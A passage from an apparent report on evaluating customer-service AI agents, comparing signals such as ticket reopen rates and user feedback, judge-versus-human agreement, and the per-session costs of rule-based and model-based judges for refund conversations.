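| A reopened ticket or a new contact about the same order | A problem the agent didn't solve | Customers also return after a correct refusal, and some give up instead |
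| A thumbs-down or a bug report | Problems nobody anticipated | Few customers respond, mostly about severe problems |
| A comparison of two agent versions on live traffic | Effects on what customers do | It takes days or weeks and may not explain the difference |

The last two rows follow Anthropic's account of these methods. A single reopened ticket is too ambiguous to label a session, but reopen rates across many sessions are useful. If customers reopen 3% of the tickets the judge passed and 20% of those it failed, the judge is probably detecting a real difference between them. If the rate is 8% in both groups, its verdicts may have little to do with whether customers got what they needed.

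Gaps in the records also cause errors. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, model and human labels agreed more than 85% of the time, with kappa above 0.8. One disagreement came from a log missing the agent's last reply. The model scored the agent 0 for proactivity, while the person scored it 1. An evaluator should report missing messages or tool results instead of silently scoring what remains.

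People still need to read some live sessions, including randomly chosen ones that the judge passed.

### What each method costs

Fixed rules add no model fees. The published costs of model judges differ by a factor of more than 60.

| Method | Model | Approximate cost per session |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on saved records | None | No model fees |
| One call on a shortened transcript (Phan and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | $0.006 |
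| Several calls per session (AgentRx, run by Phan and colleagues) | GPT-5-mini | $0.034 |
| One call per turn, for ten turns | GPT-4.1 | $0.14 |
| Nine rubrics (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $0.37 |

Only the two GPT-5-mini rows compare methods on the same sessions with the same model. In that comparison, the multi-call method cost six times as much as the single call and took almost nine times as long. It flagged 25 of the 29 failed shop sessions and the single call flagged 26, but 29 sessions are too few to show which method detects more failures.

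*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.014 per turn for a typical prompt, and the ten-turn figure is ten times that. In Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde's test, the cheapest rubric applied to ordinary shopping sessions cost about 2 cents per session, and the check of the agent's claims cost 11 cents.

In *MCAIR* (2026), GPT-4o mini used about 1,200 tokens per session when it judged only the final answer and about 5,000 when it read the whole transcript. For refunds, the judge should still read the whole transcript, because a polite failure looks most like a success in the final answer. Repeated votes are easier to give up. ADK's sample settings run the judge five times and take the majority. Mohammadi's three-vote judge took 30 seconds per session instead of 10 and was no more accurate.

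Judging can cost much less when the question is narrow. Laskar and colleagues report prices from $0.10 to $2.00 per 1,000 judgements, apparently for comparing two pieces of generated text. The cheapest model agreed less with a stronger judge (kappa of 0.38) than the most expensive model did (0.64).

For a company with 10,000 refund conversations a day, one GPT-5-mini call per session would cost about $57 a day, and scoring every session on all nine rubrics would cost about $3,700. The company could instead run the rules and the single call on every session and apply the rubrics to only 500, for about $244 a day. If a reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs six minutes per session, human review of 100 sessions would add $300, more than all the model calls in this combined plan.
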